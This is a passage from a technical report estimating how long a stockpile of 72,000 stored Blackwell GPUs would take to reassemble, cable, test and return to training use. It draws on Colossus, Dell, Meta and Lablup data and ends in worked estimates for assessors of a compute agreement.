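| Planning and study | 2:00 | 21:30 |
| Preparation on site | 1:00 | 3:45 |
| Racking and cabling | 0:10 | 3:03 |
| Network and software set-up | 3:06 | 13:32 |
| Validation | 0:35 | 5:25 |
| Solving problems | 1:20 | 6:00 |
| Total | 8:11 | 53:15 |

Racking and cabling took only 6% of the on-site assembly time. Planning, study and problem-solving took more than half. The engineers knew servers well but had never deployed an AI system. For example, they wrote an installer to a USB drive in the wrong format, and they lost an hour when a false warning about storage space led them to abort an installation. A team that had done the job before would avoid most of these delays.

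The test also leaves out the hours that Dell's staff spent in the factory. That is reasonable for stored hardware, because the factory work on a complete rack took place before the rack went into storage. But Dell's rack arrived with a current software configuration, while a rack stored for three years may need new software throughout.

The totals would not grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, because planning a cluster and setting up its control server take much the same effort for 20 servers as for two, and the engineers would have made many of their mistakes only once even in a larger installation. Dell nevertheless uses the test to claim that its large liquid-cooled racks can be running in just over six hours. The two servers in the test were air-cooled, so the result is weak evidence of how long an NVL72 rack would take.

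The three hours for racking and cabling are more useful. They cover two GPU servers, the control servers and the switches, and include switching everything on and recording its network addresses. At that rate, one crew would need about 14 hours for nine servers. A practised crew might mount and connect a server in half an hour, or nine in about five hours. For the 576 B200 servers in the earlier comparison, ten crews working ten-hour days would need three to nine days.

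The next table combines these figures for 72 GPUs in a ready hall. The times are estimates for one crew with every part it needs, and they exclude the coolant work and the cabling between racks.

| Storage form | Work | Time for one crew |
|---|---|---|
| 9 eight-GPU boards | Build 9 servers and mount them | 14–32 hours |
| 9 eight-GPU servers | Mount them | 5–14 hours |
| Parts for 18 GB300 trays, with an empty rack | Build the trays, fill the rack and place it | 33–38 hours |
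| Modules for 18 Rubin trays, with an empty rack | Build the trays, fill the rack and place it | 5–9 hours |
| 18 finished trays, with an empty rack | Fill the rack and place it | 3–8 hours |
| 1 finished NVL72 rack | Place it | 1–3 hours |

The slowest storage form to install takes little more than a day and a half of continuous work per 72 GPUs. A party can shorten this by hiring more people, as long as they have room to work and competent supervision. Assembly labour alone would therefore rarely be a reason to add months to an estimate of the time needed to return the accelerators to use.

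### Cables between racks

Whole racks save less cabling than they seem to. An NVL72 arrives with its internal NVLink cables in place, but it still needs 72 cables to the first layer of switches, the same number as nine eight-GPU servers, plus a few for storage and management.

The switches need cables between them too. A full three-layer network has about three cables per GPU, or nearly 14,000 for the 4,608 GPUs at the 64-rack site. If laying, labelling and plugging in each cable took ten minutes, the job would take 2,300 person-hours, or about six days for forty people working ten-hour days. Building all the GB300 trays would take them roughly as long.

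In a ready hall, crews can install the switches and the cables between them before any accelerators arrive. The same 40 people could then lay the remaining 4,608 cables, which run to the GPUs, in two days. They could also lay these in advance and leave the loose ends above the empty positions. However, cables of a fixed length suit only the planned layout. A hall wired for one NVL72 rack in each position would need different cables if the owner brought in servers that fill five times as many racks.

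Crews also have to handle the cables carefully. Principled Technologies' engineers had to keep to a minimum bend radius because a sharp bend can damage the fibre or copper inside. A damaged cable may still carry some data, so the fault may not appear until technicians test the network.

### Colossus

The best-known example of a fast installation is Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI set up in Memphis in 2024. Nvidia (2024) states that xAI and Nvidia built the facility and its 100,000-GPU supercomputer in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Huang has said that such a project normally takes three years to plan and another year to get working. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, outsiders had told the company to expect 24 months.

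The two figures measure different things, and some accounts confuse them. In a podcast interview, Huang said the 19 days ran from the decision to go ahead until training. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years* calls this misleading, since the period began with the hardware set-up. The Stack's *Has Elon Musk's xAI broken a supercomputer deployment record?* quotes Musk describing the period as "from getting hardware to beginning training", which agrees with Nvidia's later statement.

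Musk announced the start of Colossus on 22 July, and Hetzner (2024) reported that it came online over the Labor Day weekend at the start of September. Counting back from these dates gives rough estimates of two earlier ones.

| Date in 2024 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 May | 0 | Work begins |
| About 3 July | 62 | First rack arrives |
| 22 July | 81 | Musk announces the start; about 32,000 GPUs online |
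| About 1 September | 122 | Musk announces that the 100,000-GPU cluster is online |

The 19 days therefore leave out about two months of work on the building and any planning before May. They also leave out most of the GPUs, which were due by the end of the year. The figure of 32,000 is an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Data Center Dynamics reported at the time. Data Center Dynamics also doubted that training had begun on 22 July, because debugging a new cluster takes time.

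Electricity was one of the limits. In July, the site had only 8 megawatts from the grid, while 32,000 H100s need about 32 megawatts at one kilowatt each. xAI was believed to be using gas generators. In early September, two people with knowledge of the site told reporters that fewer than half of the GPUs were running, mainly because of constraints on power or network equipment. Later that year, *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024) reported that all of the roughly 100,000 GPUs were running at the time of a visit. Supermicro, which supplied many of the racks, sponsored the article.

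The Supermicro racks at Colossus fall between the forms in the earlier tables. Each holds eight liquid-cooled servers, with eight H100s per server, and a CDU at the bottom. Each rack has its own coolant loop, so the hall only has to supply facility water. A radiator in the rear door removes the heat that the cold plates miss, so xAI did not need very large air handlers. Crews cut every fibre cable to length, fitted its connectors and labelled it. With nine network connections per server, 12,500 servers need 112,500 connections, not counting the links between switches.

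If 32,000 GPUs really were installed in 19 days, crews added an average of about 1,700 a day, or 26 racks. This is close to a best case, because the hardware was new and its suppliers were helping on site. Kennedy attributes the speed to a "surge of experts" working together. A party with old accelerators and no help from Nvidia would probably take longer.

By the strict definition, the reassembly time for all 100,000 GPUs would have been well over 19 days, since most were not yet running. If the limit on training is low, the extra time needed to start the rest offers little protection, because 32,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about nine hours at the speed assumed earlier.

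xAI's next expansion was no faster. The company says it added another 100,000 GPUs in 92 days, an average of about 1,100 a day. It also gives 276 days for the whole period from breaking ground to 200,000 GPUs, which is 62 days more than the two building periods combined. The extra time suggests that xAI counted only the days of active construction, and an assessor who compares the record with another project should check that both use the same starting point.

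### NVL72 racks in 2025 and 2026

Companies have published fewer complete timelines for NVL72 clusters than for Colossus. *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories*, an article by Martin on Nvidia's blog, gives the shortest time for a single rack. It reports that Dell can build a GB200 NVL72 rack, test it, ship it, test it again at the customer's site and hand it over within 24 hours. That is possible only when the factory has every part, the customer is nearby and the position in the hall is ready, but it shows that the rack itself does not require weeks of work.

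Martin also reports that one of Dell's largest customers chose the company to deploy 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in six weeks. Converge Digest reports a slower deployment, with 50,000 GPUs in the first six weeks, or about 1,200 a day, and 100,000 a few weeks later. Neither source names the customer or the type of server. The customer may have been xAI, since Dell was one of the two suppliers of servers for Colossus. If so, Dell's record is not independent evidence.

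Large cloud companies have continued to get faster at bringing hardware into use. Microsoft told investors that it had cut its "dock-to-live" time, the period from a GPU's arrival to its first use, by nearly 50% in its largest regions during the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. A quarter earlier, it had reported a reduction of nearly 20% since the beginning of the year. Microsoft gave no times in days, so these percentages cannot be used to estimate how long a stockpile would take to install. They do suggest that installation times from 2024 and early 2025 are too long for an experienced operator with current hardware.

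Early units of a new generation take longer to bring into service. CoreWeave (2026) announced on 1 June that it was the first cloud company to have a fully validated Vera Rubin NVL72 rack in operation, using Dell's servers. Nvidia says this followed months of joint engineering. Much of that work went into learning how to run the new design, and later owners can benefit from it. A party that has never run the type of rack it has stored may have to repeat some of it.

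ServerNews' *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода* (2026) describes Nvidia's DSX Pod, a modular data centre that combines seven Vera Rubin NVL72 racks with their network, cooling and electrical equipment. Nvidia claims that the pod takes two weeks to deploy on a prepared site instead of about six months, but this figure is for a reference design and is not a measured result. If the figure proves accurate, a party that already owned such modules could have 504 GPUs in place in two weeks without a conventional data hall, though it would still need a site with enough electricity.

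### Blackwell servers reportedly rebuilt in China

Dismantled AI accelerators have reportedly been returned to use. In December 2025, The Information reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Six unnamed sources said the servers were first installed in data centres in countries that could legally buy them, then dismantled and brought into China in pieces. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) repeats this account but does not independently confirm it.

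In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, the sources also said that smugglers and their clients preferred eight-GPU servers, such as those with the HGX B200 board, to the GB200 NVL72 because the servers were smaller and easier to transport. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no evidence of "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about data centres that had been taken apart and rebuilt elsewhere. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but said it pursued every tip.

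If the account is true, people outside the manufacturer's normal service network rebuilt several hundred eight-GPU servers well enough to develop a large model on them. Dismantling would then only delay a capable company. The length of the delay is unknown because the published accounts do not give the dates when the servers were taken apart or when they ran again.

Ease of reassembly is another reason the reported preference for servers makes sense. To run at full speed, an eight-GPU board needs only a matching host server, while NVL72 trays need scarce cable cartridges and switch trays.

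## Testing the cluster until it can hold a training run

Once the racks have power, coolant and cables, the thousands of machines in them have still never worked together, and one faulty GPU can slow or stop a training run on all of them. Operators therefore test individual parts first, then racks, then the network, and finally run trial training jobs on more and more of the cluster.

### From first power to a working rack

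*ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a comparison of companies that rent out GPUs, lists the steps for bringing up an NVL72 rack that is new or has a new cable cartridge. The companies say this takes from nine hours to several days.

Technicians first check that all 27 trays line up with the connectors behind them. They then install compatible versions of firmware, the built-in software that controls each component, on the processors, NVLink switches and network cards. The switch firmware also has to match the GPU drivers they install later.

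Next, technicians start the switch trays and calibrate the NVLink connections. The circuits at each end of a copper link adjust their signals until the link is stable at full speed. If a link fails or settles at a lower speed, technicians reseat or swap parts until they find the fault. If they have to replace a cartridge, they start again from the first step. They then install the operating system on the 18 compute trays, confirm that all 72 GPUs can reach one another, and join the rack to the cluster network.

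The pattern of failures helps to locate a fault. A single dead link usually means a damaged pin or wire. If every link on one GPU is dead, that GPU is probably at fault. If all four GPUs in a tray lose their links, the tray or its slot is faulty. Random failures across the rack suggest a bad cartridge. Technicians can also swap the suspect tray with another to see whether the fault moves with it.

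A rack that worked before storage still needs most of these steps, because transport can shift its connectors and its firmware will be out of date. An eight-GPU server needs similar checks, but its NVLink connections are all on one board, so there is less to align and a fault delays only eight GPUs.

Updating firmware across a whole cluster can take longer than updating one rack. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes an update that stopped automatically after six days because too many machines had restarted badly. Those machines had hung before the update reached them, so the team excluded them from the safety check and finished nine days later. The update moved zone by zone because customers' jobs were running, but the owner of an idle cluster could update many racks at once.

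### Wiring for 72,000 GPUs

Nvidia's *Network Fabrics* describes a network for up to 9,216 GPUs in 128 NVL72 racks. Each GPU has one 400-gigabit port connected to one of 512 leaf switches. The leaf switches connect to 384 spine switches, which connect to 144 core switches. At full bandwidth, the design needs one cable per GPU at each of the three levels, or 27,648 cables in total.

At the same ratio, 72,000 GPUs would need 216,000 cables. But three layers of 64-port switches can connect at most 65,536 GPUs at full bandwidth, by the formula given earlier. The owner would need either switches with more ports or a fourth layer of switches, and the fourth layer would bring the total to 288,000 cables.

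Another option is to provide less bandwidth at the top of the network. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network that reduces bandwidth between large groups of GPUs by a factor of 2.8. With the same reduction in its top layer, a three-layer network for 72,000 GPUs would need about 170,000 cables.

Storage and management need their own connections. In Nvidia's design, each compute tray has four 200-gigabit ports for them, or 72 per rack. Each rack also has at least 53 low-speed management ports: 27 on the switch trays, 8 on the power shelves and at least one on each compute tray.

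| Connections for 72,000 GPUs | 1,000 NVL72 racks | 9,000 eight-GPU servers |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink wiring already in place | 5.2 million wire pairs in 4,000 cartridges | Built into the boards |
| Cluster network ports | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| Cluster network cables, all layers | 170,000–288,000 | 170,000–288,000 |
| 200-gigabit storage and management ports | 72,000 | About 36,000 |
| Low-speed management ports | At least 53,000 | At least 9,000 |

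More than nine tenths of the wires in an NVL72 cluster are inside the racks, but the cluster network needs as many cables as it does for any other storage form.

After cabling, operators check that every cable leads to the right port and measure how fast pairs of machines exchange data. They then test larger groups with an "all-reduce", in which every GPU contributes numbers and receives the total, as in training. A slow result can reveal a damaged cable.

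### Burn-in and early failures

Burn-in means running hardware at full load for hours or days before giving it real work. New electronics tend to fail most often at the start because weak solder joints and marginal memory cells break down the first few times they heat up. The parts that survive then fail at a lower, steadier rate until they begin to wear out.

In hardware that ran for a year before storage, many of the weakest parts have already failed. But the storage damage described earlier may cause new faults when the hardware warms up again. There appear to be no published failure rates for accelerators after long storage, so the best available guide is experience with new clusters.

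In its *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese phone maker Vivo describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily hardware failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1%. At those rates, 9,000 servers would have 180 failures a day at first and 9 a day later. *SIGMA* (2025) covers a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators of a new type. Between March and early August 2025, the share of them available for work rose from 86.3% to 98.3%. The longest run of a large job without a failure rose from 24 hours in March to 80 hours in July.

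These gains depended on engineering work as well as time. Vivo's engineers targeted recurring faults and excluded bad machines, while the *SIGMA* cluster gained software that found and isolated faults automatically. A party with experienced staff and good diagnostic software could therefore improve its cluster faster than one that only left its machines running.

RDP, a hardware vendor, recommends 48 to 72 hours of burn-in. Nanos and colleagues explain that the test is meant to make all the parts expand and contract together, so the whole rack should run at once. A thousand racks can go through burn-in in the same three days as one if the building can power and cool them all. Repairs are harder to do in parallel. RDP warns that a four-hour repair can become a two-week outage if a replacement tray has to clear customs.

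Some GPUs produce wrong numbers without crashing. This silent data corruption can spoil a model before anyone notices. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes a check that Meta uses during burn-in on AMD GPUs. The check compares the results of all the GPUs in a server and identifies the one whose results differ. This check caught more than twice as much corruption as the manufacturer's tool.

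### Trial runs of growing size

Tests on a few machines can miss faults that appear only at full scale. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) analysed a South Korean cluster of 63 eight-GPU B200 servers. A storage bottleneck appeared when 60 servers worked together but not in tests with two to four. In the same training project, processing speed fell by 22% when the team expanded from 16 servers to 60, and a data-loading fault once delayed the start by more than eight hours.

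Slow servers were another problem. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Some had become slow without reporting an error, and the operators noticed only when they compared sessions. Removing a few bad servers can therefore help a cluster more than another general round of tests.

Operators can start using a cluster before the last rack is ready. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that, starting with its fourth TPU generation, Google used each 64-chip rack as soon as that rack had been installed and tested. The optical switches between racks made this possible because they can leave out a missing or broken rack.

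An experienced operator using familiar hardware would probably need one to two weeks to go from installing the last rack to a stable full-scale run. This estimate allows several days for bringing up the rack, three days for burn-in, and the rest for trial runs and repairs. A team new to the hardware might need one to three months. If the planned run is short, either team could accept more failures and start sooner. At Colossus, xAI began training before most of the GPUs were running.

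### How often a large cluster stops

Even a well-tested cluster keeps failing, and a larger one fails more often. If failures are independent and any one of them stops the run, then

M = m / N,

where M is the average time between interruptions, m is the average number of GPU-hours per interruption and N is the number of GPUs.

The best-known measurement comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. GPUs and their memory caused roughly half of them. Meta still kept the job running about 90% of the time.

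In later data from Meta, Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, this is a little over half the Llama 3 rate. For 100,000 GPUs, however, they report one failure every 18 minutes, whereas the smaller job's rate would imply one every 50 minutes. Either the two figures count different events or large clusters have extra ways to fail. The table applies each rate to 72,000 GPUs.

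| Cluster | GPUs | Time between failures | GPU-hours per failure | Time between failures with 72,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 servers, Lablup | 504 | 78 hours | 39,000 | 33 minutes |
| Llama 3, Meta | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 | 42 minutes |
| Recurring job, Meta | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | 70 minutes |
| Estimate for a larger cluster, Meta | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 | 25 minutes |

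The Lablup figure is based on only 17 failures in 55 days, some of which may not have stopped a job. All four rates are for working clusters, so stored hardware would probably fail more often in its first weeks back in use.

Cables cause fewer failures than some estimates suggest. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from Alibaba in which 0.057% of the links between servers and their first switches fail each month. At that rate, 72,000 links would have about 41 failures a month. On Meta's 32,000 GPUs, switches and cables caused about 5% of interruptions. *MCCL* (2026) cites a more pessimistic calculation that if each network link lasts five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs fails within half an hour.

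The cost of an interruption depends on how quickly the operator can restart. If each restart takes r minutes, the share of time left for training is roughly

1 − r / M.

In Meta's tests with about 100,000 GPUs, a restart took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, ten-minute restarts leave 44% of the time for training. Reserve GPUs shorten the search for a replacement, but setting up communication between all the GPUs takes longer in a larger cluster. This setup took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

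Meta solved this by dividing the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. When one group fails, the others continue, and the failed group catches up later. This cut the delay to three minutes and raised the useful share to 80%.

These losses matter mainly for long runs. The earlier figures for 100,000 H100-equivalents assumed no interruptions. If the cluster spent only 44% of its time training, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take 6.4 hours instead of 2.8, which gives other countries little extra time to respond. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take 266 days instead of 117, or 146 days with Meta's improved method.

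A less experienced team might be unable to use a very large cluster at all. In Lablup's data, the median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours with manual ones. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a team with about 13,000 GPUs that took 1.9 hours to recover from each failure would spend half its time recovering. With 72,000 GPUs, the next failure would usually come before the team had recovered from the last. An assessor should therefore ask whether the party has run a cluster of similar size before.

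### The NVL72's early faults

The first NVL72 racks were much less reliable than the servers they replaced. Late in 2024, Liu and Gardizy's *Nvidia Customers Worry About Snag With New AI Chip Servers* reported that the GPUs were overheating and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the rack design several times. Data Center Dynamics reported similar problems in the 36-GPU rack. Other early racks had coolant leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* cites a Financial Times report that suppliers had solved these problems well enough to begin shipments around the end of March 2025.

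The NVLink connections remained a problem for longer. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported in August 2025 that nobody had yet completed a large-scale training run on the racks. The copper cartridges were still unreliable after extensive burn-in, and operators had poor tools for finding the faults.

Nvidia traced part of the trouble to a firmware bug that made NVLink connections lose synchronisation over time. Nanos and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Nvidia was releasing a fix, version 1.3, that month. They still expected significant hardware faults, especially in the two-rack NVL36x2, whose longer cables weaken the signal. A GB200 rack stored before the fix would need the new firmware. Without it, the rack could pass a short test and then fail during a long run, because the bug took time to appear.

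By 2026 the racks were good enough for frontier work. In October, *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) credited the first phase of Meta's gigawatt-scale cluster with making its Muse models possible. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that also published the 2025 accounts, wrote that Nvidia had worked hard to fix Blackwell's copper connections and expected production of Rubin racks to grow faster as a result. No operator appears to have published an interruption rate for NVL72 racks comparable to the one for Llama 3, so it is unclear whether the racks are now as reliable as eight-GPU servers.

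### Losing one GPU out of eight or 72

When a GPU fails in an eight-GPU server, the operator can replace the whole server with a spare and lose the use of seven working GPUs. In an NVL72, one faulty part can force the operator to take all 72 GPUs out of service. A failed compute tray directly removes only four GPUs, and a failed switch tray should only reduce bandwidth, but a damaged cartridge can stop the rack for a day or more.

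Operators deal with this by keeping spare trays inside each rack. Some contracts count a rack as working if 16 of its 18 trays, or 64 GPUs, are available. If each tray works 99% of the time and trays fail independently, all 18 work at once 83% of the time (0.99¹⁸), and at least 16 work 99.9% of the time. Nanos and colleagues found one provider that guaranteed only 95% availability for such a rack, probably because a failure in a cartridge or other shared part can disable many trays at once. CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next* claims 99% uptime for whole racks, with software that finds faults and replaces bad trays automatically.

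ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta* (2026) reports that more than 11% of the accelerators in Meta's Prometheus cluster have failed or are spares. Two spare trays in an 18-tray rack also come to 11%, so Meta may be using 64 GPUs in each group of 72. The Lablup cluster kept only three of its 63 servers as spares, just under 5%.

With the same proportions of spares, about 64,000 of 72,000 stored GPUs could train at once in NVL72 racks, and about 68,600 could in eight-GPU servers. A party in a hurry could start with all 72,000, but it would have no tested replacements when the first GPUs failed.

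## Worked estimates for 72,000 stored GPUs

An assessor can put all the steps from the decision to the training run into one formula:

R = max(S, P) + I + C + T − O.

R is the reassembly time, and every term is in days:

- S is site work, from the decision until the building has power and cooling for the accelerators.
- P is the wait for missing parts, from the decision until the last one arrives.
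- I is installation, from the first machine entering the hall until the last one is in place and cabled.
- C is commissioning, in which crews fill the coolant loops, start the machines and update their firmware.
- T is testing, from burn-in through trial runs until a training run holds at the intended scale.
- O is overlap, the days the formula would otherwise count twice because installation, commissioning and testing partly run at the same time.

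Only the longer of S and P adds to the total time, because parts can arrive during construction. If construction takes twelve months and the parts take six, getting the parts sooner would not return the GPUs to use any earlier.

Overlap is hard to estimate directly because crews start the first machines while others are still bringing in the last. The whole term C + T − O is easier to estimate, since it is the time still needed after the last machine is in place. The estimates below use F for this finishing time, so R = max(S, P) + I + F.

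Hiring more people shortens only some of these terms. A job that needs W hours of labour takes W / (n × h) days if n people each work h hours a day. But deliveries, the wait for a cold rack to warm up and three days of burn-in take the same time regardless of staffing. If installation takes 28 days and finishing takes a fixed 14, doubling the crews cuts the total from 42 days to 28, and doubling them again cuts it to 21.

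### What each storage form still needs

The three stockpiles each contain 72,000 Blackwell GPUs. One consists of loose socketed modules, one of 9,000 air-cooled eight-GPU servers and one of 1,000 complete NVL72 racks. The counts below follow from the parts lists and network designs described earlier.

| Item | Loose modules | 9,000 servers | 1,000 NVL72 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU boards | 9,000 | In place | Not needed |
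| Heat sinks for GPUs | 72,000 | In place | Cold plates in place |
| Host processors | 18,000 | In place | In place |
| Memory sticks | 288,000 | In place | Memory in place |
| Network cards for GPU traffic | 72,000 | In place | In place |
| Server power supplies | 54,000 | In place | Power shelves in place |
| Empty racks | 2,250–4,500 | 2,250–4,500 | None |
| Cluster network switches | 5,600–8,100 | 5,600–8,100 | 5,600–8,100 |
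| CDUs of 1.8 MW, before spares | None | None | 67 |
| Air cooling | 129 MW | 129 MW | 17 MW |

The number of CDUs is the racks' 120 megawatts divided by the capacity of the large model in Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025). About 64 would be enough for the 115 megawatts that reach the coolant. Supermicro also sells a version of the rack with a built-in 250-kilowatt CDU. A party that stored this version would already have 1,000 of these CDUs and would need only facility water from the building for cooling.

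The base estimates assume that the party owns the network switches, cables and shared storage. They also assume that a ready hall suits the storage form, so a hall for the racks already has its CDUs.

### The inputs

Each input is labeled "measured" if someone timed or observed it, "documented" if a company, survey or news report states it, and "assumed" if it is an estimate. A figure calculated from several inputs takes the label of its weakest input.

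Cabling is the slowest part of installing the racks. The cluster network needs 170,000 to 288,000 cables, and storage and management add about 125,000. At ten minutes each, that is 49,000 to 69,000 hours of work, or 20 to 28 days for 250 people working ten hours a day. Moving the racks takes ten days with 20 crews, and flushing and filling them takes about as long with 35 pumps. The low estimate of 10 days therefore applies only if the party had already laid the cables. The high estimate of 60 days includes time to replace every coolant seal, which would take 20 technicians 56 days.

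Industry data support the middle estimate of 28 days. DIGITIMES and CIO Dive reported a rate of nearly 1,000 racks a week for large cloud companies in early 2025. This must be their combined rate, because NVIDIA's *NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) put the output of all its factories at about 1,000 racks a week that August. If four companies shared the work equally, each would have needed four weeks for 1,000 racks.

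In a Principled Technologies test, mounting two GPU servers took 25 minutes and connecting them to the cluster network took 35. At that rate of half an hour per server, 50 crews could install 9,000 servers in nine days. The middle and high figures use the rates at Colossus. The job would take 43 days at the earlier rate of an estimated 32,000 GPUs in 19 days, and 66 days at the later rate of 100,000 GPUs in 92 days.

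Loose modules need more work before they can go into a rack. If technicians spend ten minutes fitting each module and one to two hours building each server, the work takes 21,000 to 30,000 hours in total, or 11 to 15 days for 200 people. Mounting can begin after about five days, while assembly continues, so storing the GPUs as loose modules adds only about five days to installation.

The wait for the servers' other parts is much longer. Desmond (2026), in *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here's how to cope*, quotes an analyst who says companies used to waiting 30 to 45 days for equipment now wait 6, 12 or even 18 months. Memory is the main cause, and a party with loose modules needs 288,000 memory sticks. The middle estimate uses 6 months and the high estimate uses 18. Both assume that the eight-GPU boards, which come only from Nvidia, arrive within the same time.

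The finishing time is one week for an experienced team whose hardware has few faults, two weeks in the middle case and three months for a team new to the machines. Experience with new hardware suggests that three months is not extreme. Lockwood (2026) notes in *GTC 2026 recap* that Microsoft had a GB200 NVL72 running in October 2024, but OpenAI released no model trained even partly on such racks until December 2025. Those 14 months include deliveries, training and work on the model itself, so they are not a finishing time, but they show that a finished result can come long after the first working rack.

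| Input, in days | Low | Middle | High | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, ready hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | Assumed |
| S, no hall | 168 | 365 | 896 | Low measured, middle assumed, high documented |
| P, server parts for loose modules | 0 | 182 | 547 | Low assumed, others documented |
| P, boards for loose modules | 0 | 182 | 547 | Assumed |
| P, CDUs for racks without a hall | 84 | 210 | 547 | Middle assumed, others documented |
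| I, loose modules | 14 | 48 | 71 | Assumed |
| I, servers | 9 | 43 | 66 | Low assumed, others documented |
| I, racks | 10 | 28 | 60 | Assumed |
| F, all forms | 7 | 14 | 90 | Assumed |

### With a ready hall

| Storage form | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose modules | 21 days | 244 days (8 months) | 708 days (23 months) |
| 9,000 servers | 16 days | 57 days (8 weeks) | 156 days (5 months) |
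| 1,000 NVL72 racks | 17 days | 42 days (6 weeks) | 150 days (5 months) |

The low estimates are within five days of each other because they assume that nothing is missing. For the loose modules, they assume that the party has also stored 9,000 boards and all the server parts, perhaps in another warehouse. An assessor who finds only the modules cannot rule this out.

If the party has to buy those parts, the storage form determines most of the return time. In the middle estimate, waiting for the parts takes 182 of the 244 days, and the extra assembly takes five. A party that could take memory and processors out of ordinary servers might wait less, but it would still need the boards. If nobody would sell it boards, the modules could not return to use at full speed, so even the table's high figure would not apply.

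In the middle case, GPUs stored in racks return to use only two weeks sooner than GPUs stored as servers. This gap is weak evidence that racks are faster, because the two installation rates come from different companies and years. The coolant work on the racks runs in parallel with the cabling, so it adds little time unless the seals have aged badly.

The low estimates require crews to install 7,000 to 8,000 GPUs a day, about three times the rate of Dell's reported 100,000 in six weeks. No operator has documented an installation that fast. But Dell's customer may have had to wait for new hardware or power, and a party with a complete stockpile and a ready hall would not. The low estimates are therefore possible, but only for a party that has planned the work and trained the crews beforehand.

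The low column also uses the best value for every input, and the high column uses the worst. Real cases will usually have a mix of good and bad values, so most should fall well inside the range.

### Without a ready hall

The low figure for site work comes from xAI's second large site in Memphis. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, date the project's start to 7 March 2025, when xAI bought an existing warehouse. By 22 August, 168 days later, they counted 119 chillers there, with roughly 200 megawatts of cooling capacity, enough for about 110,000 GB200 GPUs. They add that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to build as much.

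A site with chillers may still lack power. Ontiveros and colleagues saw neither a substation nor turbines at the warehouse. xAI had bought a former power plant across the state border in Mississippi, where seven 35-megawatt gas turbines were running, and was building power lines between the two sites. It relied on a turbine rental company, and the state had allowed the turbines to run for up to 12 months without a permit. A party without similar access to electricity would probably need more than the 168 days.

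A more typical project is the New Jersey data centre that the developer DataOne built for Nebius, a cloud company. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) report in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that DataOne planned to finish a 50-megawatt building in four months. Late suppliers added two months. The shell went up quickly, but the power and cooling equipment took far longer. Knuhtsen et al. estimate that the building took 10 to 11 months to complete, which they still consider very fast. The middle figure of 12 months lies between this building's time and that of the 15-month project.

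The high figure is for a site that needs a new substation with large transformers, which take 128 weeks on average to arrive. The work could take even longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that a data centre can take more than four years from the purchase of the land, and they expect permits and a missing gas pipeline to delay one Oracle site in New Mexico until 2029. But a government in a hurry could override many of the objections that hold up a private company.

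| Storage form | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose modules | 184 days (6 months) | 422 days (14 months) | 1,052 days (35 months) |
| 9,000 servers | 184 days (6 months) | 422 days (14 months) | 1,052 days (35 months) |
| 1,000 NVL72 racks | 185 days (6 months) | 407 days (13 months) | 1,046 days (34 months) |

In this case, the time needed depends mainly on when the building is finished. The missing boards, server parts and CDUs all arrive before then, and technicians can build the loose modules into servers during construction. Owning complete racks therefore saves the party at most 15 days.

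Colossus reportedly had fewer than half of its GPUs running after 122 days, so that timeline is consistent with the low estimate of six months for a whole stockpile.

Part of a stockpile can start running much earlier than the whole. The first 25 megawatts in New Jersey were ready after about seven months, enough to power roughly 200 NVL72 racks, or 15,000 GPUs. If each GPU is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about eight hours. For an agreement with a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations, the seven months matter more than the 13 months in the table.

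Delays are common even at well-funded sites. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* reports that satellite data from SynMax, which tracks construction, pointed to possible delays of more than three months at about 40% of AI data-centre sites. A three-month delay would raise the middle estimates to 16 or 17 months for every storage form.

### What changes the result most

The table changes one assumption at a time in the middle estimate for 1,000 racks in a ready hall.

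| Change | Reassembly time | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 days | – |
| 10% of GPUs fail after storage | 64 days | 22 days |
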